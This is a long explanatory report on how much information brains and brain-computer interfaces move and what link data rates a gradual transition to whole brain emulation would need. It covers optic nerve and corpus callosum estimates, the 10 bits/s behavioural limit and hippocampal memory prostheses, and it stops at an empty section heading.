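# Bandwidth between biological brains and external computing during a gradual transition to emulation

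## What is a gradual transition to emulation, and what does bandwidth mean in it?

Brains work largely through neurons, cells that signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that each last about a thousandth of a second. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion connections between them, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a collection of views from MIT researchers. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

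*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that only gives the right outputs a simulation, and reserves "emulation" for a model that also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, the model will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain in this sense. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to its synapses (the contacts between neurons) measures about one cubic millimetre, and they had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

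In a gradual transition, a living brain exchanges more and more data with external computing. External computing is any hardware outside the biological brain that does cognitive work for it, whether implanted, worn or remote. Over time, the hardware takes over most or all of that work. Part of the appeal is that a person would seem to have time to notice any loss and turn back. How true this is depends on the route and on how much data the link between brain and hardware can carry.

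### Four routes from brain to computer

The most direct route to emulation is scan-and-copy. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) describes a procedure in which technicians preserve the brain by vitrification (cooling it into a glassy solid) or plastination (filling it with plastic), cut it into sections, scan them, and run the resulting model on a computer. Because the brain is destroyed before the model starts, scan-and-copy has no hybrid stage, the period in which biological tissue and external computing together produce one person's thought and behaviour.

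In clump-by-clump replacement, almost every stage is a hybrid, part brain and part computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early account of it in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986). A robot surgeon opens the skull of a fully conscious patient, scans a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface, and writes a program that models the clump. The program receives the same inputs as the neurons. Once surgeon and patient are satisfied that the program is accurate, tiny relays let the patient switch between the clump and the program by pressing a button. If the patient feels no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the clump, and repeats the procedure on the neighbouring clump, until no brain is left.

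The procedure would have to move quickly because the brain has so many neurons. Wiley and Koene calculate that finishing in 100 days, working around the clock, would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. Finishing in a day would take a million a second. The remaining calculations are this report's, not theirs. Their figures imply about 86 billion neurons, or some 860 million of Moravec's clumps. If the patient spent one minute checking each clump with the button, one at a time, the operation would last around 1,600 years. At the 100-day pace, 100 clumps would be replaced every second. A practical version would have to check clumps automatically or in large batches, and the patient could personally judge only a tiny sample.

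Moravec also offered a route for people who find this too invasive, which leaves the brain mostly in place. He suggested cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres, and connecting both severed ends by cable to an external computer. Surgeons had already cut the callosum in some patients with epilepsy, apparently with few side effects. At first the computer would only pass messages between the hemispheres and monitor them. From this traffic it would learn to think as they do, and eventually it would insert its own messages. As the original brain faded from natural causes, the computer would take over the lost functions until the mind "finds itself in the computer". He added that better scanning might one day do the same through a helmet or headband, without surgery.

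Steven Novella, a neurologist, describes a similar idea in NeuroLogica Blog's *Digital Immortality* (2007). He leaves the hemispheres joined and adds an artificial brain with massive connections to both, so that it relates to them roughly as they relate to each other. The artificial brain models itself on the processing it reads until it duplicates each biological function and, increasingly, the person's memories. At first, the person might notice only that learning has become easier. Later, they think with both parts at once. Novella says the person could switch off the artificial part and return to purely biological consciousness, but they would lose large portions of their memory and abilities. Eventually, the artificial part might have hundreds or thousands of times the capacity of the biological one, and losing the original brain might reduce the person's neurological function by about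 0.1%. He calls this loss negligible and expects that the person would hardly notice their brain's death.

The 0.1% figure deserves some suspicion because it is a ratio of processing capacities. It measures what the person loses only if everything that matters is spread across the hybrid in proportion to capacity. If the artificial part did 99.9% of the processing but had none of the experience, the death of the biological part would be a total loss. Novella sees no scientific reason why a machine with the right structure and function could not be conscious, but using 0.1% as the measure of loss assumes that such a machine would be conscious and doesn't support the claim.

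The remaining route needs no overall plan. A person hands tasks such as remembering, planning or calculating to outside services one at a time, until the services do most of the person's mental work. The closest thing to a detailed version is Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, as retold by Moravec, in which hackers reach a computer network through terminals that both read and induce brain waves. One character, an old woman with advancing senility, writes routines to replace each ability as she loses it. She appears extraordinarily quick online, and she hopes to finish replacing herself before she dies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a darker, related route in which competition drives minds to outsource more and more of themselves.

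Moravec's essay also describes a computer, worn like a pair of glasses, that observes its owner for decades, learns to imitate them and takes over their life when they die. It might monitor brain waves, but it mostly records behaviour, so in the terms of Zanichelli and colleagues it is a much more detailed version of the diary. A lifetime of behaviour might be enough to build a convincing mimic without determining what went on inside the person's head. This is one reason the capacity of the link matters so much to anyone who wants more than a mimic.

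### Three senses of bandwidth, and latency

Engineers and commentators use the word "bandwidth" for quite different quantities. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the capacity of an interface from the neural states that a system can tell apart or induce, and both of these from what a person can actually use, confirm and express. Put as rates, the distinction gives three definitions:

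- **Device data rate:** the raw bits per second that an interface records or delivers, whether or not they carry anything useful.
- **Neural information rate:** the bits per second that the recorded or induced activity carries about what the brain is doing.
- **Usable rate:** the bits per second that a person can choose, express or take in, as measured in behaviour.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Someone who picks one target out of 32 equally likely ones conveys 5 bits, so two correct picks a second give a usable rate of 10 bits/s.

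In the N1, a brain implant made by the company Neuralink, the device data rate is far higher than the rate at which a user can control a cursor. Neuralink lists 1,024 electrodes, each sampled 20,000 times a second at 10 bits per sample, which comes to about 200 million bits per second. The implant's radio can transmit only about 1 million bits per second, and the company has invited outsiders to find better ways to compress the signal. In Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), the first human recipient, Noland Arbaugh, controlled a cursor at up to 8.0 bits/s, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Dividing the recording rate by Arbaugh's top rate gives about 25 million raw bits for each bit of cursor control. Users have improved since, but not by orders of magnitude. By January 2026, several had passed the 8 to 10 bits/s of able-bodied mouse users,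 according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays the company's claims.

The other 25 million bits are not wasted. Jiang explains that the brain activity relevant to a task is noisy and widely spread, so recovering even a slow signal reliably may take vastly more raw data. He also cites a survey by Zheng and Meister, which found that people typing, moving, perceiving or remembering tend to work at around 10 bits/s whatever the task. If so, much of the limit comes from the person, and extra electrodes will raise the rate only to a limited extent.

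In Arbaugh's case, the two rates moved in opposite directions. In the weeks after surgery, some of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain, leaving fewer working electrodes, and his daily peak fell to about 2 bits/s. Neuralink then changed its recording algorithm, decoding and user interface, and his performance rose to about 8 bits/s, higher than where he had started, so the number of electrodes would have been a poor guide to what he could do.

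Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) measured the neural information rate directly in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*. They tested the Connexus implant, made by their company, Paradromics, in two sheep. They played rapid sequences of pure tones, recorded from the auditory cortex on 421 channels, and trained a neural network to identify from the recordings which tone the animal had just heard. Because they knew which tones they had played, they could calculate how much information about them the network recovered. The averages were 202 bits/s in one sheep and 230 bits/s in the other. The neurons may well have carried more, since this method counts only the information about tones that the network recovered. The sheep were hearing tones rather than choosing or expressing anything, so the result does not raise the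 usable rate.

Latency is the delay between an event on one side of a link and its effect on the other, and a high rate does not guarantee a short delay. Perkins and colleagues break their delay of 56 milliseconds into about 1 for measurement, 5 for filtering, 5 for grouping the data into time bins, and 45 for gathering enough neighbouring bins to make a good guess. Most of the delay therefore comes from choosing to wait for more data. *SONIC*, a preprint on the same benchmark, reports a rate still over 100 bits/s with a total delay of 11 milliseconds. A hybrid brain would face the same trade-off between gathering data and responding quickly, because hardware that replaces tissue has to produce its output in time for the surrounding neurons to use it. Moravec described a version of this constraint, in which his patient's computer has a speed control that stays on "slow" for as long as the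 simulations must keep pace with the old brain.

The routes put different demands on a link. Scan-and-copy has no live link. Outside services need little more than a decent usable rate, because the person only requests things and takes in the results. A phone already allows this. Clump-by-clump replacement and the callosal cable depend on neural information rate and latency, since the person never chooses most of the signals they carry. Jiang argues that decoded activity becomes a person's expression only when the person selects, recognises and authorises it. Unlike present interfaces, Moravec's computer inserts its messages before that step, into the process that forms the choice, so the person has no chance to authorise them.

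### What could be lost

Loss of function is a decline in what a person can perceive, remember, decide or do. Other people can measure it if they think of the right test. The patients in Moravec's account of callosal surgery showed almost no sign of a deficit in daily life. But when experimenters showed them the written word "brush" and asked them to find the object among others, they picked it out at once with the right hand, while the left hand wandered. The left hemisphere, which handles language, could no longer pass the word to the hemisphere that controls the left hand.

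Loss of experience is a decline in what it is like to be the person, whether or not their behaviour changes. It is far harder to measure. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist in the McGovern Institute's collection, says that no theory of consciousness is developed enough for us to trust any measurement of it, and that a theory that worked for human brains might still fail for machines. David Chalmers's defence of gradual uploading depends largely on the claim that experience could not gradually disappear while function stayed intact, but this claim is disputed.

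Another concern is loss of personal identity, where the person at the end is not the person who began. Those who proposed the routes disagree about when this would happen. Moravec regards a person as a pattern and a process, so he considers a faithful copy as good as the original. Novella thinks a copy is someone else, and warns that even gradual replacement might amount to being slowly replaced by a copy. Wiley and Koene hold that either slow replacement and scan-and-copy both preserve identity or neither does. Even a replacement neuron sits some tens of microns from the original, they argue, and nobody can name a non-arbitrary distance or speed of replacement at which identity would suddenly fail.

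Their argument assumes a flawless procedure and ignores practical reasons for preferring one method to another. A person could accept every step of it and still want to go slowly, because real procedures go wrong and a slow one may allow a halt. We can therefore study noticing a loss and going back mostly without considering identity, except where identity changes the answer, most obviously with backups. If a transition fails and doctors restart the person from a stored copy, Moravec would call that a recovery, minus the experiences since the copy was made, while on Novella's view the patient is still dead.

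### The argument from time to notice

The hope that a gradual transition would allow people to catch their own mistakes appears in pieces across this literature, and no author seems to have stated it whole. Reconstructed, it has five premises:

1. The transition passes through hybrid stages.
2. Those stages last long enough for a loss to be found and acted on.
3. If something is being lost, signs of the loss appear before the last step.
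4. Someone notices them, whether the person, their family, a doctor or an instrument.
5. The loss can be undone, and the people concerned would choose to undo it.

If all five premises hold, a person on the way to emulation would get a warning early enough to act on it. Bandwidth matters mainly for the first two premises. A brain cannot share its thinking with hardware faster than the link allows, so if links improve slowly, the sharing should grow slowly too.

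Even hardware already inside the skull does not guarantee hybrid stages. Wiley and Koene describe a variant in which billions of artificial neurons sit beside the biological ones, monitor them long enough to model their behaviour, and then replace them all at once when a master switch is flipped. Preparation might take years without any time spent in a hybrid stage. A slowly growing link would not help here, because its data would only have been used to prepare for the switch.

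Whether a transition is long enough depends on the reversal window, the time between when a loss can first be detected and when it can no longer be undone. Suppose a memory loss becomes detectable in the third year of a transition, and the tissue that could restore the memory is dead by the fifth. The window is two years, and testing, arguing and deciding all have to happen within that time. A fifty-year transition could still have a window of a week if the loss became detectable only near the end.

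Help from the hardware may also hide signs of decline in the biological brain. Vinge's character appears to improve while declining, because each new routine compensates for a lost ability. In Novella's proposal, the person may eventually not even notice when their biological brain goes to sleep. He presents this as a sign of success, and it may be one, but it also means that feeling well is no longer much evidence of the biological brain's condition.

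Going back also means losing more as the transition proceeds. In Moravec's operation, the patient can switch back to a clump only until the surgeon removes it. Novella's hybrid keeps its biological half for much longer, but the longer a person has relied on the artificial half, the more memory and ability they lose by turning it off. Someone who notices a faint loss in the twentieth year might have to give up most of what they have learned in those twenty years to find out whether the loss was real.

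## How much information do brains already move?

The brain's own high-bandwidth links suggest what an artificial link would have to match. The obvious comparison is the corpus callosum, which Moravec's cable would replace. Nobody can record from all of its fibres at once, so any figure for its data rate is an estimate. Researchers know the optic nerve much better, and their method for working out its data rate also works for the callosum, though with more guesswork.

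### From spikes to bits

All the spikes on a fibre look much the same, so the information they convey depends on their timing. To measure that information, researchers divide time into short bins and note whether the fibre fired in each one. The more patterns the fibre could have produced in a second, the more information the actual pattern can carry.

Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, give a formula for the most that a fibre could carry. Call its average firing rate R and the length of a bin Δt. The chance of a spike in any one bin is then p = R × Δt, and the capacity C, in bits per second, is

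C = [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / Δt

The part in brackets is the information in one bin, and dividing by Δt turns it into a rate. For a fibre that fires four times a second, with bins of 5 milliseconds, p is 0.02 and the capacity is about 28 bits/s.

Real fibres carry less, because their spikes are partly predictable and partly noise. Koch and colleagues measured the noise by showing guinea pig retinas the same short films 60 to 100 times and counting any variation between showings as noise. Predictable patterns took up 9% of the cells' capacity and noise took up 65%, leaving 26%, which they round to 30% in their worked examples. At that efficiency, a fibre firing four times a second carries about 8.5 bits/s, or 2.1 bits per spike. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a range of 1 to 4 bits per spike for many types of neuron and use 2 as a rule of thumb.

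The choice of time bin can greatly change the estimate. The same fibre's capacity falls to about 10 bits/s if spike timing matters only to the nearest 100 milliseconds, and rises to about 38 bits/s if it matters to the nearest millisecond. Zheng and Meister cite optic nerve fibres that signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, but in one of Koch's tests, the spike times of one cell type varied by 43 milliseconds from one showing of the stimulus to the next.

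Noise matters just as much. Koch and colleagues mention reports that fibres in the frog's auditory nerve sometimes use about 90% of their capacity when responding to natural sounds. Combining coarse timing with 30% efficiency gives about 3 bits/s for the fibre, while fine timing with 90% efficiency gives about 34. Estimates of the information carried by the same recorded spikes could therefore differ by a factor of more than ten.

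### The optic nerve

Koch's films imitated the motion eyes normally deal with, such as moving objects, the flow of a scene as an animal walks, and the small movements of the eye itself. Koch's team identified seven types of retinal cell, whose average rates ranged from 6 to 13 bits/s per cell. From these rates and the estimated number of cells of each type, the team calculated a total of 875,000 bits/s for the roughly 100,000 fibres of the guinea pig's optic nerve.

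The human optic nerve has about ten times as many fibres as a guinea pig's, which would put it at roughly 10 million bits/s, as Live Science reported. This assumes that human fibres behave like a guinea pig's and that each fibre is an independent channel. Neighbouring cells partly repeat one another, however, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the real total would depend on how much the cells' signals overlap.

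Zheng and Meister reach a much higher figure for the same nerve, 100 million bits/s, by multiplying a million fibres by 50 spikes a second and 2 bits per spike. Most of the gap comes from the firing rate. Particularly strong stimuli can produce 50 spikes a second, but the guinea pig cells averaged only 3 to 8 in response to natural scenes. The lower figure is therefore closer to what the nerve carries in ordinary use, while 100 million bits/s is closer to its capacity.

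The numbers are even larger upstream, in the cones, the light-sensitive cells used for daytime vision. A cone produces a continuously varying voltage instead of spikes. This voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, and can change some 20 times a second. From these figures, Zheng and Meister calculate a capacity of 270 bits/s per cone, or 1.6 billion bits/s for the 6 million cones in one eye. The retina therefore compresses the picture by a factor of at least ten before the signal leaves the eye.

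Koch and colleagues suggest that the eye uses a million slow fibres rather than a few thousand fast ones partly to save energy. Sending 300 bits/s takes about 140 spikes a second in total if each fibre fires 4 times a second, but about 270 if each fires 40 times. Spikes use a lot of energy, so many quiet fibres need less than a few busy ones. This makes a link harder to build, because the information is spread thinly over a huge number of fibres.

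### The other senses and motor output

Zheng and Meister's estimate of about a billion bits/s for total input from the senses covers only the cones of one eye. It leaves out hearing, touch, smell and the sense of where the limbs are. The evidence on hearing in the sources above comes from single fibres or small samples. For example, Perkins and colleagues recovered about 200 bits/s from sheep, which is a minimum for one patch of auditory cortex.

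Matt Angle makes a rough estimate for movement in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by Paradromics, the company behind the sheep experiments. He takes 14 groups of joints, gives each one ten possible positions, and updates them ten times a second, so describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits/s. Ignoring that joints move together and that their next position is usually easy to predict from the last makes this figure too high, while allowing only ten positions makes it too low, since many joints can be controlled to within a degree. The estimate also covers only the body's position, and the nerve traffic needed to hold that position may be much greater.

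### The corpus callosum, worked through

The calculation below is original arithmetic and not a published estimate. It assumes 200 million fibres, a common textbook figure, each firing four times a second. Zheng and Meister say that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, typically fire a few times a second. That makes 800 million spikes a second in all. The formula from Koch and colleagues then gives the rate under three coding assumptions:

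| Assumption | Timing that matters | Share of capacity used | Bits/s per fibre | Bits/s for the callosum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 ms | 30% | 2.9 | 0.6 billion |
| Middle | 5 ms | 30% | 8.5 | 1.7 billion |
| High | 1 ms | 90% | 34 | 6.8 billion |

In the low case, p is 0.4 and each bin can hold 0.97 bits. At ten bins a second, the capacity is 9.7 bits/s, and 30% of that is 2.9 bits/s. The formula is only approximate here, because a fibre can easily fire twice in a tenth of a second. The middle case uses the timing and efficiency that Koch and colleagues used for the eye. In the high case, p is 0.004 and each bin can hold only 0.038 bits. At a thousand bins a second, the capacity is 38 bits/s, and 90% of that is about 34 bits/s.

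The middle case seems the most reasonable because it implies 2.1 bits per spike, in line with the usual measurements. The high case implies 8.5 bits per spike, about twice the top of the measured range, and the low case implies 0.7, slightly below the bottom. If half of the fibres run in each direction, the middle case gives a little under a billion bits/s each way.

If the fibres fired once a second instead of four times, the middle estimate would fall to about half a billion. The result is also proportional to the fibre count. The noise figure is less certain than for the eye, because nobody can replay the same state of a hemisphere 60 times and see what changes. Zheng and Meister point out that apparent noise in the cortex may be a reliable signal about something the experimenter does not control, such as an itch on a monkey's head.

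The largest uncertainty is how much the fibres repeat one another. If ten fibres on average carried the same message, all three estimates would fall by a factor of ten. They could fall much further, because researchers who study the parts of the brain closest to decisions and movement often summarise the activity of millions of neurons with two or three slowly changing variables. If those variables captured everything, the callosal fibres from those areas would carry very little information. But Zheng and Meister suspect that the activity looks simple because the animals in these experiments make the same few choices over and over. They imagine scientists studying the visual cortex using only a rotating propeller as the stimulus, and concluding that two variables explain most of what the cortex does.

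Moravec's own figure for the callosum is higher, but it comes from a piece of fiction. *An Invasive Approach to High-Bandwidth Neural-Electronic Interfaces* is an invented journal paper, dated 1971 and signed by three imaginary scientists, Wyckoff, Kamar and Wright, who connect a computer to the callosum of a squirrel monkey and get it to play chess. In the paper, the human callosum has 500 million fibres at about ten hertz each, for a total of "several gigahertz", or 5 billion spikes a second. Converting this to bits requires a coding assumption. Under the middle assumption, it would be about 8.6 billion bits/s, five times the estimate above.

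The fictional paper also puts the bandwidth of the senses at a few kilohertz and that of the callosum at about a million times as much. If two human optic nerves together carry 20 million bits/s, the middle estimate for the callosum is only about 85 times that. The callosum is still a very wide channel, but Moravec's numbers come from a story, so citing them as measurements is a mistake.

### Ten bits per second

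People's behaviour conveys information far more slowly than any of this. Jiang takes the usable rate of about 10 bits/s from Zheng and Meister, and it is based on almost a century of measurements of how people perceive, decide and act.

Their first example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. With dozens of keys to choose from, each keystroke could carry 5 or 6 bits, but English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit on average, which gives 10 bits/s. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister says this rate means the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

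Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers don't explain the low rates, because rates are similar in contests where people look first and move later. When Tommy Cherry solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, he spent about 5.5 of them inspecting it. Specifying a scrambled cube takes 65 bits, so he took it in at about 12 bits/s. Memory champions, who must retain the information for minutes, stay within about a factor of two of 10 bits/s. One memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits/s, and another took in the order of a shuffled deck of cards at about 18 bits/s.

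Some of Zheng and Meister's figures are well above 10 bits/s. Reading is listed at 28 to 45 bits/s and object recognition at 30 to 50. They list speech at 39, but the rate depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), which compares human speech with animal communication, cites 39 bits/s for the sounds of speech and about 13 for its words. A few entries are also doubtful. Zheng and Meister give top Tetris players about 7 bits/s, but their stated assumptions, 36 possible placements and three or four pieces a second, imply 15 to 21. Together, the figures suggest that people manage somewhere between 5 and 50 bits/s, a spread that hardly matters in a comparison with a billion bits/s.

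A more serious concern is that Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. If a typist blinks or hits the right key a little harder, the text stays the same and the count does not change. This is sensible for typing, but it makes the answer depend on the task chosen. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". These signals are hard to dismiss as noise, because correcting a stumble matters for staying upright.

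Sauerbrei nevertheless called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Zheng and Meister themselves distinguish a fast "outer brain", which handles the senses and muscles in parallel, from a slow "inner brain" that makes decisions. Sauerbrei's objection counts against their broader claim that human behaviour as a whole, including movement, runs at 10 bits/s, but much less against the claim about what people can deliberately choose or report.

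They also consider whether the brain absorbs large amounts of information without the person noticing. Their example is a group of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual wiring adapted to a narrower range of orientations. They calculate that each kitten learned only about 2 bits, even if it learned the new range perfectly. This kind of unconscious learning therefore involves very little information, but other kinds, such as learning to ride a bicycle, could involve more. The calculation also doesn't cover the signals that keep a rider balanced from moment to moment.

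Angle objects that people experience more than their choices convey. He imagines a game in which a player sees a picture of a cat or a dog and throws a basketball into the left or right hoop to show which it was. The choice conveys one bit per picture, but the player also sees the animal, feels the ball and adjusts the throw. Angle's company sells implants with high data rates, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the example is good. Zheng and Meister would reply that people take in less of a scene than they think, since vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze and dinner guests who close their eyes can describe little of the room. This shows that people can report very little, but it is harder to say whether they also experience very little.

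It is also unclear whether a direct link would raise the limit. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never be able to get around it. Jiang, more cautiously, notes that all existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist, and experiments would have to measure its size.

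### Why so much traffic produces so little output

The main figures, side by side, are:

| Channel | Fibres or cells | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one human eye | 6 million | 1.6 billion (capacity) | Zheng and Meister |
| Human optic nerve, strong stimuli | 1 million | up to 100 million | Zheng and Meister |
| Human optic nerve, natural scenes | 1 million | about 10 million | Koch and colleagues, scaled up from guinea pigs |
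| Human corpus callosum | 200 million (assumed) | 0.6 to 6.8 billion, middle case 1.7 billion | Original arithmetic, with the formula from Koch and colleagues |
| Callosum in Moravec's fiction | 500 million | none given (5 billion spikes/s) | *An Invasive Approach* |
| One neuron in the cortex | 1 | about 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Posture of the body | 14 joint groups | about 465 | Angle |
| Deliberate human behaviour | whole person | about 10 (range 5 to 50) | Zheng and Meister |

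The middle estimate of the information rate across the corpus callosum is about 170 million times the rate of deliberate behaviour. A single cortical neuron firing a few times a second carries about as many bits per second as all of a person's deliberate behaviour.

Part of the explanation is that the rates measure different things. The internal rates include every distinguishable signal, and include the same information again each time one group of neurons passes it to another, while the behavioural rate measures only the final choice. If each of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons carried 10 bits/s, the total would be a trillion bits/s, but much of that would be the same information counted repeatedly.

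Another part is selection. The eye sends a whole scene because the brain does not know in advance which detail will matter. A driver needs the mirror one moment and the speedometer the next, and ignores nearly everything else. The reverse happens in the brain's output to the muscles. A single decision to throw a ball becomes a large set of signals, followed by a stream of corrections as the arm moves.

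None of this explains why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be much smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once. A shortage of neurons seems an unlikely reason. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decision-making, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. They tentatively suggest that the brain may need its billions of neurons to reroute different information to different small tasks every few hundred milliseconds. Making a cup of tea takes about 45 such tasks. If they are right, much of the brain's internal traffic goes into deciding which 10 bits to use next, and experiments in which a person or animal repeats one simple task would largely miss that traffic.

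## What data rate would each degree of coupling need?

The data rate a link needs depends on where it joins the brain. Someone who only asks a computer questions needs very little, while hardware that replaces scattered neurons would have to track activity across most of the brain at once. The figures below are neural information rates except where stated, and the calculations are this report's own unless a source is named. Where researchers have counted fibres but not measured their information rate, the calculations reuse the middle assumption of 8.5 bits/s per fibre, which could be wrong by a factor of three or four in either direction.

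### Outside services and replaced senses

A usable rate of 50 bits/s in each direction is enough for an outside service, since people express about 10 bits/s and read at 28 to 45 bits/s.

Replacing a sense takes a much higher data rate if the replacement is to match the natural one. One optic nerve carries about 10 million bits/s in ordinary use. Existing implants use far less because patients learn to interpret a crude signal. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) puts the command traffic for stimulating implants at thousands of bits per second, rising to millions for devices with many channels. So a sense can work crudely on between a tenth and a ten-thousandth of the optic nerve's rate. In a gradual transition, a person who accepted such a replacement would lose some function because of the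 link's low data rate.

A replaced sense also needs some data to flow from the brain back to the computer. Most visual implants send preset patterns of stimulation regardless of how the brain responds, according to UCSB's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant*. In the work it describes, researchers recorded the responses in one blind participant's cortex and used them to adjust the stimulation.

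### Replacing the hippocampus

Researchers have come closest to replacing a brain module in the hippocampus, which helps to form new memories. Signals pass through it from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. The review *Memory Prosthesis* describes how Theodore Berger's group used a chemical to damage the connection between the two regions in rats, then replaced that connection with a chip while the tissue on both sides stayed alive. Electrodes recorded spikes on the CA3 side, a model predicted how CA1 would normally have responded, and other electrodes stimulated CA1 in that pattern. On a task that required remembering an earlier sample, the rats succeeded less than half the time without the chip and over 90% of the time with it.

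The human trials have been more modest. *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, 2018) describes a study of eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for diagnosis. The patients looked at images and tried to recognise them later. The team recorded the firing patterns that accompanied correct answers, built a model of them for each patient, and used it to stimulate the hippocampus during later trials. Performance rose 37% above baseline in one test and 35% in another, which used images the patients had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. Robert Hampson, who led the study, described the stimulation "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it".

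Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed 25 patients and concluded that those with a history of brain injury benefited more. Their pooled results hardly support this. With stimulation meant to help, scores rose by 14.8% in patients without such a history, 15.8% in those with repeated mild or moderate injuries, and 14.1% in those with serious ones. The groups differed more clearly under the wrong stimulation, which lowered scores by 14.8% in the seriously injured group and barely changed them in the uninjured group. The team also excluded pictures of buildings, for which one of its two kinds of stimulation had always made memory worse. The team had reasons to think the category was badly designed, but excluding it after seeing the results makes the stimulation look better than it was.

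In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested whether stimulation could carry specific content. For each of 14 patients, they derived one fixed pattern for each of five kinds of image, such as animals or tools. Among 67 combinations of patient and category, stimulation with the matching pattern significantly improved memory in 9 and worsened it in 5. Across all categories, three patients improved significantly and four got worse. Results were better among the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of whom improved in at least one category. But each comparison had only about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect, because the patients could complete so few trials. The study also does not independently confirm the 2022 results, since 12 of the 14 patient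 codes appear in both papers.

The data rates in the 2024 trial were very low. The equipment could stimulate at most 16 channels, each no more than 20 times a second. If each channel either fires or stays silent in each 50-millisecond slot, that comes to 320 bits/s. Exact timing within the slots could raise the figure about fourfold. The trial used far less than this capacity, because each four-second pattern was one of five stored patterns, and choosing among five takes only 2.3 bits.

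In Physics World's *neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*, Brent Roeder explains how so little input could help by comparing the device to a waiter who holds up a whole tray by supporting part of it. The device supports part of the neural activity to lift the rest. If he is right, the living hippocampus supplies nearly all the information, and we can learn little from the trials about the data rate a replacement would need.

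A better guide is the number of fibres that connect such a module to the rest of the brain. The sources used here give no human count for the hippocampus, only for the cortex. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, estimate that 2.43 billion axons, the fibres that carry spikes away from neurons, run between 360 areas of the human cortex. Each axon joins two areas, so an average area has about 13.5 million axons entering or leaving it. At 8.5 bits/s each, they carry about 115 million bits/s. If the hippocampus is broadly similar, a full replacement would need about 360,000 times the rate the trial equipment could deliver.

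The rat hippocampus provides a separate check. *The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system* puts the number of main cells in the rat's CA3 at 300,000. Relaying all their spikes would take about 2.6 million bits/s. That covers only one stage of a small animal's hippocampus, so a figure of around 100 million bits/s for a human module seems plausible, though it could be several times too high or too low.

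Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* that others have read too much into the small human trials, and note that direct stimulation of the hippocampus has often impaired memory. *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls present memory devices "still largely exploratory". Nobody has yet replaced a person's hippocampus with a working substitute.

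### Linking at the level of a hemisphere

The data rate of a link like Moravec's callosal cable depends most on the coding assumption, then on the fibre count. Rosen and Halgren estimate 260 million fibres by multiplying the fibre density seen under a microscope by the area of the callosum in brain scans. That raises the middle estimate from 1.7 billion bits/s to about 2.2 billion. Using the lower of the two published densities they discuss would bring the count back to about 195 million. *The Axon-Myelin Unit in Development and Degenerative Disease* cites about 800 million, which would mean 6.8 billion bits/s. An artificial brain like Novella's, which connects to each hemisphere as the hemispheres connect to each other, would need two such links. With 260 million fibres in each link, the middle estimate for the pair is about 4.4 billion bits/s.

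Few of these fibres connect any one pair of areas, and Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022), in *The highways and byways of the brain*, call the numbers "astoundingly small". Rosen and Halgren find a median of about 1,300 axons between an area in one hemisphere and an area in the other, and 6,200 between two areas on the same side. At the usual rate, these would carry about 11,000 and 53,000 bits/s. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the best-known language regions, share only about 780,000 axons on the left side of the brain under Rosen and Halgren's stricter definition. That gives 6.6 million bits/s, less than one optic nerve carries.

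A device that joined a few chosen areas could therefore have a fairly modest data rate. Finding the right 1,300 axons among 260 million and contacting each one would be harder than achieving that rate.

### Replacing tissue neuron by neuron

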